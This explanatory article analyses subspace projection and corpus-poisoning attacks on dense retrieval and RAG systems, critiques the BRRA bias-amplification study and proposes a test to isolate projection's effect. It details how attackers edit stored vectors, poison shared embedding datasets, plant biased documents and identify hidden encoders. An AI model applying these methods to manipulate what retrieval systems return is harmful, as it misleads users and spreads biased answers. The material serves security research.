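# Subspace projection attacks on dense retrieval and their transfer across embedding models

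## How does vector search rank documents, and where can an attacker intervene?

Dense retrieval searches text by meaning instead of by shared words. A neural network turns each document and each query into an embedding, a list of numbers with a fixed length. The search system returns the documents whose embeddings are most similar to the query's. Many search engines and chatbots that look things up before they answer work this way.

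Since the ranking depends on the embeddings, anyone who can influence a document's embedding can influence where the document ranks. A subspace projection attack enlarges the part of the embedding that already points towards a chosen query. Most attackers can't edit embeddings and can only publish text for the system to embed, often without knowing which neural network it uses. If they don't know, they need a document prepared on one network to work on another, which researchers call transfer. How well an attack works depends on some fairly simple geometry and on what the attacker can access.

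### From text to a ranking

An encoder is a network that produces embeddings. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) used two encoders, one for questions and one for passages. Both started from BERT, a general-purpose language model, and output 768 numbers. Training raised the score of the passage that contained the answer to a question, relative to passages that did not. An encoder trained this way can match "bad guy" to "villain", although they share no words. On a collection of real Google queries, the top 20 results contained the answer for 78.4% of questions, compared with 59.1% for BM25, the standard keyword method. Many later models use a single network for both queries and documents.

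The passage encoder doesn't take the question as input, so the operator can embed the whole collection in advance. Karpukhin and colleagues did this for 21 million Wikipedia passages and indexed the results with the open-source library FAISS. Only the query still needs embedding at search time, which makes the method fast. This also matters for security, because the system compares the query with the stored vectors and does not reread the documents. A document's text and its vector are separate records, and the comparison doesn't check that they still belong together.

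Two common measures of similarity are the dot product and cosine similarity. The dot product multiplies the matching coordinates of two vectors and adds up the results, so it scales with the vectors' lengths. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by both lengths, so it depends only on the angle between the vectors. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Suppose embeddings had just two coordinates and a query about repotting a cactus had the embedding q = (3, 4), whose length is 5.

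| Document | Stored vector | Length | Dot product with q | Cosine with q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, on repotting cacti | (4, 3) | 5 | 24 | 0.96 |
| B, on houseplants in general | (10, 5) | 11.2 | 50 | 0.89 |
| C, on desert geology | (5, 0) | 5 | 15 | 0.60 |

Cosine similarity ranks A first, but the dot product ranks B first because B's vector is more than twice as long, even though it points slightly further from the query. Length here means the vector's magnitude, not the document's word count. A top-k search returns the k highest-scoring documents, so the choice of measure decides which document the user gets when k = 1, but the user gets both A and B when k = 2.

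Many systems rescale every embedding to length 1, which makes the dot product equal to cosine similarity, so an attacker gains nothing from a long vector. *Topic Is Not Agenda* (2026) rescales embeddings this way in a comparison of four embedding models, including the open Qwen3-Embedding-8B and Google's commercial Gemini Embedding 001.

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system combines the top k documents with the user's question, and a language model writes an answer from the combined text. The user may never see the documents, so a person is less likely to notice an odd one.

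### Splitting a vector in two

Take document B again. Part of its vector points along the query and the rest points sideways. The projection of a vector d onto the line through q is

proj(d) = (d · q / q · q) q

and it is the closest point to d on that line. For B the fraction is 50/25 = 2, so the projection is (6, 8). What remains is (10, 5) − (6, 8) = (4, −3), which is perpendicular to q because 4 × 3 − 3 × 4 = 0. Georgia Tech's *Orthogonal Projections*, a set of lecture slides, proves that every vector splits in exactly one way into a parallel part and an orthogonal part like these.

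B's dot product of 50 comes entirely from the parallel part, because the orthogonal part adds zero. The cosine is the length of the parallel part divided by the length of the whole vector, or 10/11.2 for B, so it depends on both parts. It is negative if the parallel part points away from the query. Someone who wants a higher dot product therefore has to lengthen the parallel part, but can also raise the cosine by shrinking the orthogonal part.

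The embeddings of several queries span a subspace, which is a plane if there are two queries whose embeddings do not lie on one line through the origin. Projecting a vector onto a subspace means finding the point in the subspace closest to that vector. In three dimensions, the projection of (1, 2, 3) onto the horizontal plane is (1, 2, 0), and the orthogonal part is (0, 0, 3). To compute a projection, one chooses perpendicular directions that span the subspace, projects onto each and adds the results. *Orthogonality and Projections*, a section of the textbook *Coordinated Linear Algebra*, stresses that the sum is wrong if the directions are not perpendicular. This matters in search because queries on one topic tend to have similar embeddings, so adding up their separate projections would count the shared direction several times.

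*Bias Amplification in RAG* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes subspace projection as one component of an attack that makes chatbots' answers more prejudiced. The formula projects a document's embedding onto the embedding of a single query, so the subspace has only one dimension, although the term can suggest more.

### What the attacker can touch

The attack is simplest for someone who can write stored vectors. In the example, changing the vector for C, the page on desert geology, from (5, 0) to (3, 4) raises its cosine with the cactus query to 1 and moves it to first place, though its text is unchanged. If the system uses raw dot products, (30, 40) would score 250, far above every other entry.

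An attacker could get this access by breaking in, or perhaps through careless design. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) notes that FAISS does not track who owns a document or who may write to the index, so the surrounding software has to enforce those permissions. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a route that needs no break-in. People share datasets with precomputed embeddings on platforms such as Hugging Face, and others load them straight into their own systems. An attacker can upload a copy with malicious vectors added and wait for someone to use it. Wang and colleagues assume that their attacker can both modify embeddings and add documents.

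*Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) describes an attacker who has read access to the stored embeddings, perhaps after a data breach, and tries to reconstruct the original documents from them. This threatens privacy but does not change the ranking.

The ability to contribute text is much more common, since many collections take in wiki pages, crawled websites or documents that users submit, and the system embeds whatever arrives. Corpus poisoning means adding documents to such a collection to change what it returns. An adversarial document is one written or altered to rank higher than its content warrants. The attacker in *ToxicRAG* (2026) may add one document per targeted question but cannot delete or edit existing documents. Research has concentrated on this kind of access. Of the 64 attack papers that Xu, Zhang and colleagues classified in *A Survey of Secure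 Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), 42 cover attacks that plant malicious content before retrieval, and only five cover attacks that mainly interfere with retrieval itself.

An attacker might also alter the encoder. Li and colleagues describe backdoors in which poisoned training data teaches the model to map any text containing a trigger word to a chosen place in the embedding space. Backdoored encoders are a separate subject, because whoever controls the encoder can change where every text is embedded, which makes the question of how to move one document under a fixed encoder much less interesting.

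An attacker who can write vectors directly is far more powerful than one who can only contribute text. A stored vector can be any list of numbers, whereas a text attacker can reach only the embeddings that the encoder produces from actual text. Finding a text near a desired point is hard because text is discrete, so a small step in embedding space may not correspond to any edit. The text must also carry the attacker's message while producing the right embedding, whereas someone who writes vectors can attach any message to any vector.

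An attacker who plants text can achieve much of what one who writes vectors directly can. In *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024) compared their text attack, GASLITE, with a hypothetical attack that inserts ideal vectors, each the average of the embeddings of a group of targeted queries. With ten adversarial documents aimed at one topic, the text attack achieved most of the ideal vectors' success on every model compared. Ben-Tov and Sharif note that these vectors are not guaranteed to be optimal, so the best possible vector attack may do better. Their text attack also required complete access to the encoder and produced passages that often ended in gibberish, which a filter for unnatural language can catch unless the attacker adapts. An attacker who writes vectors directly doesn't need such text. However, planted text survives if the operator re-embeds the collection, which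 would erase a planted vector.

### What the attacker knows

Papers describe many attackers as "black-box", and the word covers very different situations. In *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* a black-box attacker can obtain the embedding of any text. In *TriShieldRAG* a black-box attacker knows nothing about the encoder. *ToxicRAG* does not use even the encoder's name, and the attacker in *Confundo* (2026) cannot so much as send a query to the target system. It is clearer to distinguish three levels:

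- White-box: the attacker has the model's weights, and so can compute gradients, which estimate how each possible change of word would alter the embedding.
- API-only: the attacker can submit any text and get its embedding back, but cannot see inside the model.
- No access: the attacker cannot run the target's model at all, and has to prepare documents on some other model, a surrogate, or without any model.

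How much an attacker gains from having the model's weights depends on whether they can modify stored vectors or only add text. To project a stored vector towards a query, they need only the query's embedding, so API access is as good as having the weights. The weights help a text attacker much more, because without gradients they have to find a suitable text by trial and error.

Keeping the embedding model's name secret offers limited protection, because an outsider can often identify the model just by sending queries. Garra, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) tested this in *The TellTail of Embeddings*. If the system shows its search results, the outsider runs the same queries through each candidate model and looks for the one that retrieves the same passages. If the system shows only a chatbot's answers, the outsider writes queries that produce a recognisable result on one model and fail on the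 others. The method identified the model in every case with the full ranking visible, in 94.3% of attempts with only an unordered top three, and in 92.5% with only the chatbot's answers.

That test covered 53 models, and the attacker had only 19 of them. For the other 34, the correct verdict was "unknown", which gives an attacker no weights to work with. However, Ben-Tov and Sharif counted seven open models among the ten best performers at the time of their work. Correctly identifying a hidden model gives an attacker who had no access white-box access if the model is open, but leads only to API access if it is commercial.

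An attacker's success also depends on how much they know about what users will type. Ben-Tov and Sharif distinguish attackers who know the exact query, only its topic, or almost nothing. When the attacker knew the exact query, their attack, GASLITE, ranked its document first for all 50 queries tested on all nine models. When the attacker had only 25,000 sample queries to work from, 100 documents in a collection of 8.8 million reached the top ten for between 5% and 20% of unseen queries on most models. The attacker that Li and colleagues study needs no sample queries if the stored vectors are available. To succeed against unspecified queries, a document's vector has to be a hub, meaning one of the nearest neighbours of unusually many queries. How easily hubs arise depends on how a model spreads out its embeddings, and in particular on anisotropy, the crowding of embeddings around a common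 direction.

### Measuring success

Researchers mostly report the share of test queries for which at least one adversarial document appears in the top k. Ben-Tov and Sharif call this appeared@k, Li and colleagues call it the attack success rate, and Wang and colleagues call it the top-k adversarial document retrieval rate. In other RAG papers, "attack success rate" often means the share of questions that the language model answers as the attacker wanted. That is a harder test, because a retrieved document may not affect the model's answer.

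An attack's success rate is hard to interpret without k, the number of top results counted. Ben-Tov and Sharif inserted ten documents aimed at one topic and tested nine models. On all nine, these documents reached the top 100 for nearly all unseen queries on that topic, but they reached the top ten for more than half of the queries on only six models.

Mean reciprocal rank also accounts for position. Each query scores 1 divided by the rank of the highest adversarial document, or 0 if none appears, and the scores are averaged over the queries. Suppose the highest adversarial document ranks first, second and tenth for three queries, and none appears for a fourth. The share of queries with one in the top ten is 3/4, and the mean reciprocal rank is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1 + 0)/4 = 0.4. If all three had ranked tenth, the share would still be 3/4, but the mean reciprocal rank would fall to 0.075. Mean reciprocal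 rank usually tracks the first *relevant* document, in which case a high value means that the search engine is working well, so anyone reporting a figure has to say which documents it tracks.

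## What does projecting a document's vector toward a query do to its rank?

Subspace projection adds the parallel part of a document's embedding back to the embedding. Wang and colleagues write the operation as

h′ = h + λ Proj_q(h)

where h is the document's embedding, q is the query's embedding, and Proj_q(h) is the projection of h onto the line through q. The projection strength λ sets how many times the projected part goes back in. Wang and colleagues state that a larger λ makes retrieval more likely. Some trigonometry shows when that is true and how large the gain is.

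### The change in angle

Call the parallel part of the embedding p and the orthogonal part r, so that h = p + r. Adding λ copies of p gives

h′ = (1 + λ)p + r

The parallel part becomes 1 + λ times as long and the orthogonal part stays as it was. If the angle θ between document and query is less than 90°, its tangent is the length of r divided by the length of p. The edit therefore gives

tan θ′ = tan θ / (1 + λ)

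or, in terms of the starting cosine c,

cos θ′ = (1 + λ)c / √((1 + λ)²c² + 1 − c²)

The new cosine depends only on the old one and on λ, because the lengths of h and q cancel. A document with a cosine of 0.5 is 60° from the query, and the tangent of that angle is 1.73. Setting λ = 1 halves the tangent and raises the cosine to 0.756. Setting λ = 4 divides the tangent by five and raises the cosine to 0.945. The first unit of λ therefore raises the cosine more than the next three combined.

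A higher cosine improves the document's rank only if it overtakes a rival. To pass a rival at angle φ from the query, the attacker needs

λ > tan θ / tan φ − 1

If the document's cosine similarity to the query starts at 0.3 and the rival's is 0.8, the tangents of their angles to the query are 3.18 and 0.75, so λ has to exceed about 3.24 for the document to outrank the rival. A smaller positive λ raises the document's score but leaves it ranked below the rival.

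Document C, the desert geology page from the cactus example, shows the same thing. Its stored vector is (5, 0), the query is (3, 4), and the projection of C onto the query is (1.8, 2.4). Of the other documents it is ranked against, A has a cosine of 0.96 and a dot product of 24, and B has a cosine of 0.89 and a dot product of 50.

| λ | Edited vector for C | Cosine with q | Rank by cosine | Dot product with q | Rank by dot product |
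|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (5, 0) | 0.60 | 3 | 15 | 3 |
| 1 | (6.8, 2.4) | 0.83 | 3 | 30 | 2 |
| 3 | (10.4, 7.2) | 0.95 | 2 | 60 | 1 |
| 4 | (12.2, 9.6) | 0.97 | 1 | 75 | 1 |

With λ = 1, C's cosine rises a long way and its rank by cosine doesn't move at all.

Under the dot product, only the component parallel to the query affects the score, so the new score is exactly 1 + λ times the old one and has no upper limit. Ben-Tov and Sharif point out that a sufficiently long vector could, in theory, be retrieved for any query, though strictly this holds only for queries with which the vector has a positive dot product.

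Rescaling embeddings to length 1 removes this advantage only if it happens after the attacker's edit. If a system rescales embeddings before storing them and doesn't check lengths again, an attacker can write a longer vector directly into the index. The document can then score above 1, which no genuine document can do.

### Where the document starts

When the document's cosine with the query is 0, the projection is the zero vector, so the edit changes nothing at any λ. A negative cosine means the parallel part points away from the query, so stretching it makes the match worse. With λ = 4, for example, a cosine of −0.2 falls to −0.71. The attacker could make the cosine positive by lowering λ below −1, which reverses the parallel part.

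How often this matters depends on the embedding model. E5 is a family of open models whose embeddings crowd together. The Hugging Face model card for *E5-small-v2*, a small version, gives typical cosines of about 0.7 to 1.0. According to the card, the scores are high because of a setting used in training, and only their order matters. Wang and colleagues used larger models from this family, so their documents very probably started with positive cosines. A document that starts at a cosine of 0.7 needs a λ of only about 1.1 to pass a rival at 0.9.

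Other models are much less favorable to an attacker. Ben-Tov and Sharif paired toxic statements with 50 unrelated search queries and measured their average similarity on nine models, before and after their text attack, GASLITE, added words to each statement. The last column below shows the λ that would produce the same rise in score, calculated by applying the projection formula to their averages.

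| Model | Similarity measure | Statement alone | With GASLITE's added words | λ for the same rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5 | Cosine | 0.685 | 0.971 | 3.3 |
| GTR-T5 | Cosine | 0.397 | 0.957 | 6.6 |
| Arctic | Cosine | 0.166 | 0.832 | 7.9 |
| MiniLM | Cosine | 0.016 | 0.974 | About 270 |
| aMPNet | Cosine | 0.001 | 0.955 | Thousands |
| Contriever | Dot product | 0.464 | 3.453 | 6.4 |
| Contriever-MS | Dot product | 0.487 | 3.650 | 6.5 |
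| mMPNet | Dot product | 5.909 | 41.208 | 6.0 |
| ANCE | Dot product | 698.42 | 719.20 | 0.03 |

These values of λ are rough, because they come from averages and a smaller rise would often have been enough for first place. But they range from 0.03 to the thousands, so a value of λ means little without knowing the model. On ANCE, unrelated texts score around 700, and a 3% stretch covers the gap. On MiniLM and aMPNet, scores for individual queries typically varied by about 0.06 around an average close to zero. Many of those pairs must have started with a negative cosine, where no positive λ would have helped.

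Anisotropy accounts for much of the difference among the cosine models. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that E5 gives random pairs of texts similar embeddings, while MiniLM does not. So in E5, even an irrelevant document's vector has a large component parallel to the query, which the edit can lengthen. Competing documents also have high cosines with the query, so the attacker still has to close the remaining gap.

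### Why not store the query's own vector?

For a document with a positive cosine to the query, increasing λ always raises the cosine, which approaches 1 without reaching it, so no value of λ is best. Wang and colleagues nevertheless set up the choice of λ as an optimisation problem, which has no solution unless something in it penalises large values.

The same difficulty arises in *NUDGE* (2024), which has a harmless purpose. It improves a search system by moving stored document vectors closer to the queries they answer. Maximising the similarity between queries and their correct answers is an unbounded problem, because the similarity can increase indefinitely. Maximising retrieval accuracy is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known. Without limits on how far the vectors may move, either objective can also overfit, serving the training queries well and new ones badly. *NUDGE*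 therefore adds constraints to both.

As λ grows, the edited vector's direction approaches that of q. But an attacker who can carry out the projection must already have q and write access to the index. They could store q as the document's vector instead, which gives a cosine of 1 regardless of the original vector. If the aim is a high rank for one known query, copying q is simpler than projection and raises the cosine further.

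Proj_q(h) is a multiple of q, so the edit adds a multiple of the query's vector to the document's. The amount added is proportional to the document's existing similarity to the query. A document at 0.8 therefore gets a larger push than one of the same length at 0.3, although the second starts further from the query. An attacker who chose the amount freely could produce every vector that projection produces with a positive λ, and could also move documents toward the query when their similarity starts at zero or below.

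Someone who wants to avoid notice might prefer a partial edit to replacing the document's vector with a copy of the query. In the example that starts at 0.5, setting λ = 4 leaves the edited vector with a cosine of 0.76 to the original, compared with 0.5 for a copy of the query, so the document would probably still turn up in some searches on its real subject. However, an operator could detect either edit by embedding the text again and comparing the result with the stored vector, because an unaltered vector should match almost perfectly. Adding a chosen amount of q to the original vector would hide the change equally well.

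*The Distracting Effect* (2025) uses the same arithmetic on the query instead of the document, and subtracts instead of adding, to find passages that are related to a question but not to its answer. Such passages may mislead a language model. One version subtracts λ times the answer's embedding from the query's embedding, and another subtracts λ times the query's projection onto the answer's embedding. With λ = 1, the second version makes the query vector perpendicular to the answer's embedding. The person who edits the vector also runs the search, so the method needs no access to anyone's index.

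### The access that the edit requires

An attacker who edits a document needs the query's vector before the user searches, because h′ must already be in the index. Even if the attacker can predict the exact wording, they have to embed it as a query. E5, for example, expects each text to start with a label marking it as a query or a passage, and the two labels can give the same text different vectors.

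Users may phrase a question differently from the query the attacker prepared for. As λ grows, the document's cosine with the user's query approaches the cosine between the two queries. If that is 0.85, a very large λ gives the document a cosine of about 0.85 with the user's query, so it ranks below a genuine document at 0.9. An experiment that recomputed h′ for every test query would avoid this problem, but it would assume an attacker who had foreseen every query and could keep a separate vector for each.

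The attacker also needs write access to the stored vectors, because submitting the document's text would only put h in the index.

Wang and colleagues' threat model doesn't clearly provide this access. They describe poisoning an external knowledge base and write the poisoned collection as K′ = K ∪ K_p, the original documents together with the attacker's. Adding K_p is ordinary corpus poisoning. They also let the attacker modify the embedding space, but they don't explain how the attacker would write the vectors.

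An attacker who can write vectors to the index can apply the formula directly, but copying the query's vector would also work. If the attacker can only submit text, the formula gives a target vector but not the wording that the encoder would place near it. The formula therefore best describes an attacker with write access, and results from it shouldn't count as evidence about people who can only upload documents.

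Ben-Tov and Sharif give their attacker much less control. The attacker can choose a passage's text but not its tokens, the word fragments that the encoder receives. Some token sequences change when they are converted to text and tokenised again, which can ruin an attack. On E5, an earlier method that optimised tokens reached the top ten for 35% of known queries, compared with 59% for simply repeating the query in the text. Ben-Tov and Sharif attribute the earlier method's weak results mainly to this mismatch. An attacker who sets the vector directly skips both tokenisation and encoding.

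Li and colleagues, by contrast, state that their attacker inserts vectors, and set out four levels of access. In three of them, the attacker exports all the stored vectors, exports some of them, or embeds public queries with the same model. The attacker can then work out where to put the malicious vectors, but Li and colleagues assume the ability to insert them. Only the fourth level, in which the attacker poisons a public dataset, includes a way to insert them. Li and colleagues tested this method on three datasets, and at least one planted vector reached the top ten for more than 93% of queries on each. An attacker could distribute vectors edited by projection in the same way, but would have to guess what users would ask.

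### Projecting onto several queries

One response to unpredictable wording is to project onto the span of several queries instead of a single line. Put the query embeddings side by side as the columns of a matrix Q. Provided that no column is a combination of the others, the matrix that projects any vector onto their span is

P = Q(QᵀQ)⁻¹Qᵀ

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Projections onto subspaces* derives this from the requirement that whatever the projection leaves over must be perpendicular to every column. The factor in the middle, (QᵀQ)⁻¹, corrects for overlap between the queries. With a single query, P reduces to the projection onto a line. The edit becomes

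h′ = h + λPh

The matrix P is symmetric, and it leaves any vector already in the span unchanged. It follows that h and Ph have the same dot product with each query qᵢ in the set, so

h′ · qᵢ = (1 + λ)(h · qᵢ)

Every dot product grows by the same factor. The cosines also grow by a shared factor, (1 + λ)‖h‖/‖h′‖, because ‖h′‖, the length of h′, does not depend on the query. This factor approaches ‖h‖/‖Ph‖ as λ grows. A document that starts five times as similar to one query as to another therefore stays five times as similar at every λ. Negative cosines become more negative while positive ones rise.

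A large λ turns the document towards Ph, which may not be close to the queries even when the queries are similar to each other. Suppose the queries are q₁ = (3, 1, 0) and q₂ = (3, −1, 0), whose cosine is 0.8, and the document is h = (1, 2, 2). Its cosines with the two queries are 0.53 and 0.11. The projection Ph is (1, 2, 0), so the cosines cannot exceed 0.71 and 0.14, however large λ becomes. The vector (1, 0, 0), halfway between the two queries, has a cosine of 0.95 with both.

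The attacker would do better here by adding the separate projections onto q₁ and q₂, even though the sum is not the correct projection onto their span. The sum is (1.8, 0.4, 0), and its cosines with the queries are 0.99 and 0.86. It double-counts the direction the queries share, which is the direction an attacker wants. Finding the best single vector for many queries is a different problem from projecting a document onto their span.

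Including more queries also lowers the limit on how much the edit can raise a cosine. As the span grows, Ph captures more of the document's vector, and ‖h‖/‖Ph‖ falls towards 1. Once Ph is 80% as long as h, no cosine can rise by more than 25%. If the queries span the whole space, P is the identity matrix and the edit reduces to h′ = (1 + λ)h. For E5-small-v2, whose embeddings have 384 coordinates, 384 queries are enough if their embeddings are linearly independent. The edit would then lengthen the document's vector without turning it, so its cosine with every query would stay the same.

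## What does the published test of subspace projection show?

Wang and colleagues tested subspace projection in June 2025 as one part of a larger attack. The search system returned at least one planted document for every question in their main retrieval test. But the experiment doesn't show how much of this success came from projection. Several other things changed along with the vectors, and the attack also worked against a keyword search engine, which has no embeddings to project.

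### How the attack works

Wang and colleagues designed the Bias Retrieval and Reward Attack (BRRA) to make a chatbot's answers more prejudiced against a chosen group, such as elderly people. The attacker generates plausible but biased documents from pairs of descriptions of the group, one that repeats a stereotype and one that contradicts it. Projection moves the documents' embeddings towards the queries, and the attacker puts the documents into the index ahead of the genuine ones. When the chatbot gives a biased answer, the attack turns it into another document and adds that to the collection, where later searches can find it. Wang and colleagues also describe a "biased prompting strategy" that builds on the question and the retrieved documents.

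Later papers describe this design differently. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on RAG, lists BRRA as the only corpus poisoning attack on fairness. It mentions the biased documents and the feedback loop but not projection, and it classes the attack as largely black-box. *Epistemic Bias Injection* (Wu and Saxena, 2025) says that BRRA "directly perturbs passage embeddings" and warns that this can introduce errors when someone decodes the vectors back into text. The projection formula doesn't include that decoding step. The papers may disagree because Wang and colleagues' threat model doesn't make clear what access the attacker has to the vectors.

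### What Wang and colleagues measured

The experiment used four language models (GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen-2.5-32B and Llama-3-8B) and questions from two standard collections for measuring social bias, BBQ and StereoSet. BBQ has multiple-choice questions about people, always with an option saying the answer can't be determined. In StereoSet, the model fills in a blank with a stereotype, its opposite or something irrelevant. Wang and colleagues used BBQ questions on gender and disability, in both positive and negative contexts, and StereoSet items about Asian people and elderly people.

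They compared three retrievers: BM25 and two sizes of E5. The retrieval results are for StereoSet.

| Retriever | What it compares | Planted document anywhere in the results | Planted document in first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Words | 100% | About 80% with some language models |
| E5-base-v2 | Embeddings | 100% | 100% |
| E5-large-v2 | Embeddings | 100% | 100% |

The result in the third column is the same for all 24 combinations of retriever, language model and group. The measure is lenient because it has no cutoff k, so a planted document counts wherever it appears in the results. It is much harder for a planted document to rank first, but with the E5 models one did every time.

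Every chatbot also chose the stereotype more often on every type of question. The share of questions on which it did so, called the bias rate, rose most for Llama-3-8B on questions about elderly people, from 0.20 to 0.90, and least for Qwen-2.5-32B on negative gender questions, from 0.50 to 0.60. Accuracy mostly fell, though DeepSeek-R1's rose slightly on race questions, from 0.25 to 0.30.

A language model processes a document's text, not its vector, so projection can affect an answer only by changing which documents the model receives. The bias rates are therefore mainly evidence that the biased text was persuasive. Wang and colleagues don't break them down by retriever, so readers can't check whether bias rose more with E5 than with BM25. Biased answers also don't require an attack on the vectors. *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala,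 2026) found that RAG easily leads models to give biased answers even when their developers had worked to remove bias, and that the choice of retrieval method had a smaller effect.

### Did projection do the work?

BM25 scores a document by the query words it contains and gives rare words more weight. It uses no embeddings, so λ can't affect its results. Planted documents still came at the top of most BM25 searches. The most likely cause is their wording, because the attacker wrote them about the same groups and stereotypes as the questions.

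Projection may still have helped with E5. But documents that match a question this closely in wording probably have embeddings close to the question's too, so E5 might have ranked them first without any edit. A run with λ = 0 would have tested this, but Wang and colleagues don't report one. They also don't report the value of λ they used, so nobody can work out how far the edit moved the documents.

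An attacker can outrank genuine pages in a dense retriever with text alone. Wu and Saxena had a language model write persuasive passages on 452 controversial questions. They edited no vectors and had no access to the search system's encoder. Between 88% and 90% of the passages were more similar to the question than every genuine Wikipedia page in the collection. The figure was about 96% for HotpotQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and about 80% for a set of Reddit conversations. With up to ten of these passages planted per question, an undefended system lost as much as 98% of the relevant genuine pages from its top five.

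An attacker who knows the question can use an even simpler method and put that question at the start of the document. *MIRAGE* (2025) notes that the black-box versions of two earlier attacks, PoisonedRAG and HijackRAG, do just this.

Some evidence points the other way. Ben-Tov and Sharif got a 59% success rate on E5 by repeating the query, well short of BRRA's perfect score. However, they attached the query to an unrelated toxic statement, whereas BRRA's documents are about the same subject as the question. The gap could come from the subject matter, from projection or from the collections they searched.

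Indexing order may also have affected the results. In most search systems, order matters only when two documents have the same score, so adding the planted documents first should have made little difference. If it made a large difference, similarity wasn't deciding the ranking, and the experiment would be even weaker evidence about projection.

The first-place rates also vary between language models, even though retrieval happens before the language model is used. With the same documents and questions, BM25 would return the same results for all four models. The collections presumably differed because the feedback loop added each model's own biased answers as new documents. A document made from the answer to a question is likely to repeat some of the question's words, so it would rank well on both BM25 and E5 if the same question came up again, even without projection.

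Wang and colleagues also compare BRRA with two rival attacks, but this doesn't isolate the effect of projection either. One is the method from Zhong, Huang and colleagues' *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (2023). It changes a passage token by token to make it more similar to a set of sample queries, and is meant to work on questions the attacker hasn't seen. Fifty passages prepared on ordinary Google queries misled a retriever on more than 94% of questions from financial documents or online forums. *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025) points out that this method assumes access to a complete set of training queries. BRRA differs from it in the text of the documents, the attacker's access and how much the attacker knows about the questions, so BRRA's lead, however large, couldn't show which difference caused it.

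### How many questions were there?

The perfect scores probably come from very few questions. For StereoSet, all 32 published accuracy and bias rates are multiples of 1/20. For BBQ, nearly all the rates are multiples of 1/15, allowing for rounding. Most likely, each StereoSet rate comes from 20 questions and each BBQ rate from 15. Wang and colleagues do not state these counts, which are inferred from the arithmetic.

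One inconsistency in their results supports it. Their table gives Qwen-2.5-32B's bias rate on positive gender questions as 0.05 before the attack and 0.53 after it, more than a tenfold rise, but their chart shows an eightfold rise. Going from one biased answer in 15 to eight in 15 is exactly eightfold, and those rates round to 0.07 and 0.53, so the 0.05 is probably a mistake for 0.07.

If the inference is right, some of the dramatic figures rest on only a few answers. The paper's largest amplification, a tenfold increase in Qwen-2.5-32B's bias on the age questions, would be a change from one biased answer to ten. If the retrieval tests used the same 20 questions per group, then 100% means 20 out of 20. An attack with a true success rate of 86% would still get 20 out of 20 in about one test in twenty. BM25's 80% would be 16 out of 20, only four fewer than E5. Repeating the test with four language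 models adds less evidence than it seems to, because all four probably answered the same questions.

A perfect score on a small test also makes it hard to tell how much projection adds. If the text alone would have ranked first for 18 of the 20 questions, projection could have improved the result for only the other two.

### What two E5 models can show

E5-base-v2 and E5-large-v2 belong to the same family and very probably share the low training temperature that makes E5 embeddings crowd together. The temperature is a number that divides every similarity score during training. The Hugging Face model cards for E5-small-v2 and an earlier large version, *e5 large*, both list it as 0.01. The sentence-transformers library uses 0.05 by default, according to an E5 developer in the Hugging Face discussion thread *Embeddings and Cosine Similarity*.

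This difference has a large effect because training divides each score by the temperature and then takes the exponential. If the right passage scores 0.1 higher in cosine similarity than a wrong one, it gets about 7 times as much weight at a temperature of 0.05 (e²) and about 22,000 times as much at 0.01 (e¹⁰). E5 can therefore meet its training objective with very small gaps between scores, so training does little to push unrelated texts far apart.

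This makes E5 an easy target for projection, since a modest λ can be enough to outrank a rival. The two E5 models gave matching results, which suggests that model size makes little difference within the family. These results are very weak evidence about a model such as MiniLM, where projection may have no effect. They also don't show that the attack transfers, because an attacker who switches models has to compute the edit again.

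### A test that would isolate projection

The missing experiment is fairly easy to design. It would keep the documents, questions and index order fixed, turn off the feedback loop, and change only the stored vectors.

| Planted document | Stored vector | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| On the question's topic | Unedited (λ = 0) | How well the text does alone |
| On the question's topic | Projected, at several values of λ | How much projection adds |
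| On the question's topic | Moved just as far in a random direction | Whether the direction of the edit matters |
| On an unrelated topic | Unedited, then projected | How much projection adds when the text gives no help |

Documents on an unrelated topic are particularly useful because most of them would start low in the ranking and have room to rise. BM25 would serve as a check on the set-up, since its results should be identical at every λ and any difference would mean that something besides the vectors had changed. The test doesn't need a language model because its outcome is a ranking.

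Li and colleagues made a similar comparison for a different kind of vector attack. They planted malicious vectors equal to about 1% of the collection, first at the centre of all the stored vectors and then at the centres of separate clusters. The planted vectors' share of top-ten results rose from about 30% to roughly 80%. Because the number of planted vectors stayed about the same, the increase is good evidence that position matters.

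A test of projection would need several hundred questions and should report the documents' ranks as well as whether they reached the top k. It should also compute each edit from one wording of a question and search with another. Adding MiniLM, or another model with widely spread embeddings, would show whether the result depends on E5.

Nobody appears to have published such a test or a replication of the attack. Wu and Saxena reimplemented Wang and colleagues' defence, which adds noise to queries, but not their attack.

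The formula already predicts how much the edit raises a document's cosine similarity. An experiment could measure how often the higher score changes the ranking, and how often the text would have ranked as high without the edit.

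## Can one document be made to rank highly for many different queries?

Projection aims a document at one query, which does little to help an attacker who can't predict what people will type. That attacker needs a hub, a document that is a near neighbour of many queries. Hubs also arise by accident in ordinary data, and *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026) credits Radovanović and colleagues with first describing them.

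One planted vector can rank highly for thousands of queries if the queries are similar to each other and the genuine documents aren't much closer to them. This happens easily in image search. Text queries are usually too varied for a single vector, so the attacker has to plant many, each covering a group of similar queries.

### The average query

Suppose an attacker has m queries whose embeddings q₁, …, qₘ all have length 1. The attacker wants a vector d, also of length 1, with the highest possible average cosine with them. That average is

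(d · q₁ + … + d · qₘ) / m = d · q̄

where q̄ is the mean of the query embeddings. The m separate comparisons have become one. The dot product d · q̄ is the length of q̄ times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so it is largest when d points the same way as q̄. Its largest value is then ‖q̄‖, the length of the mean.

This length depends on how similar the queries are to each other. Squaring it gives the average of all the dot products qᵢ · qⱼ, including each query with itself. If every pair of different queries has the same cosine ρ, the sum contains m ones and m(m − 1) copies of ρ, so

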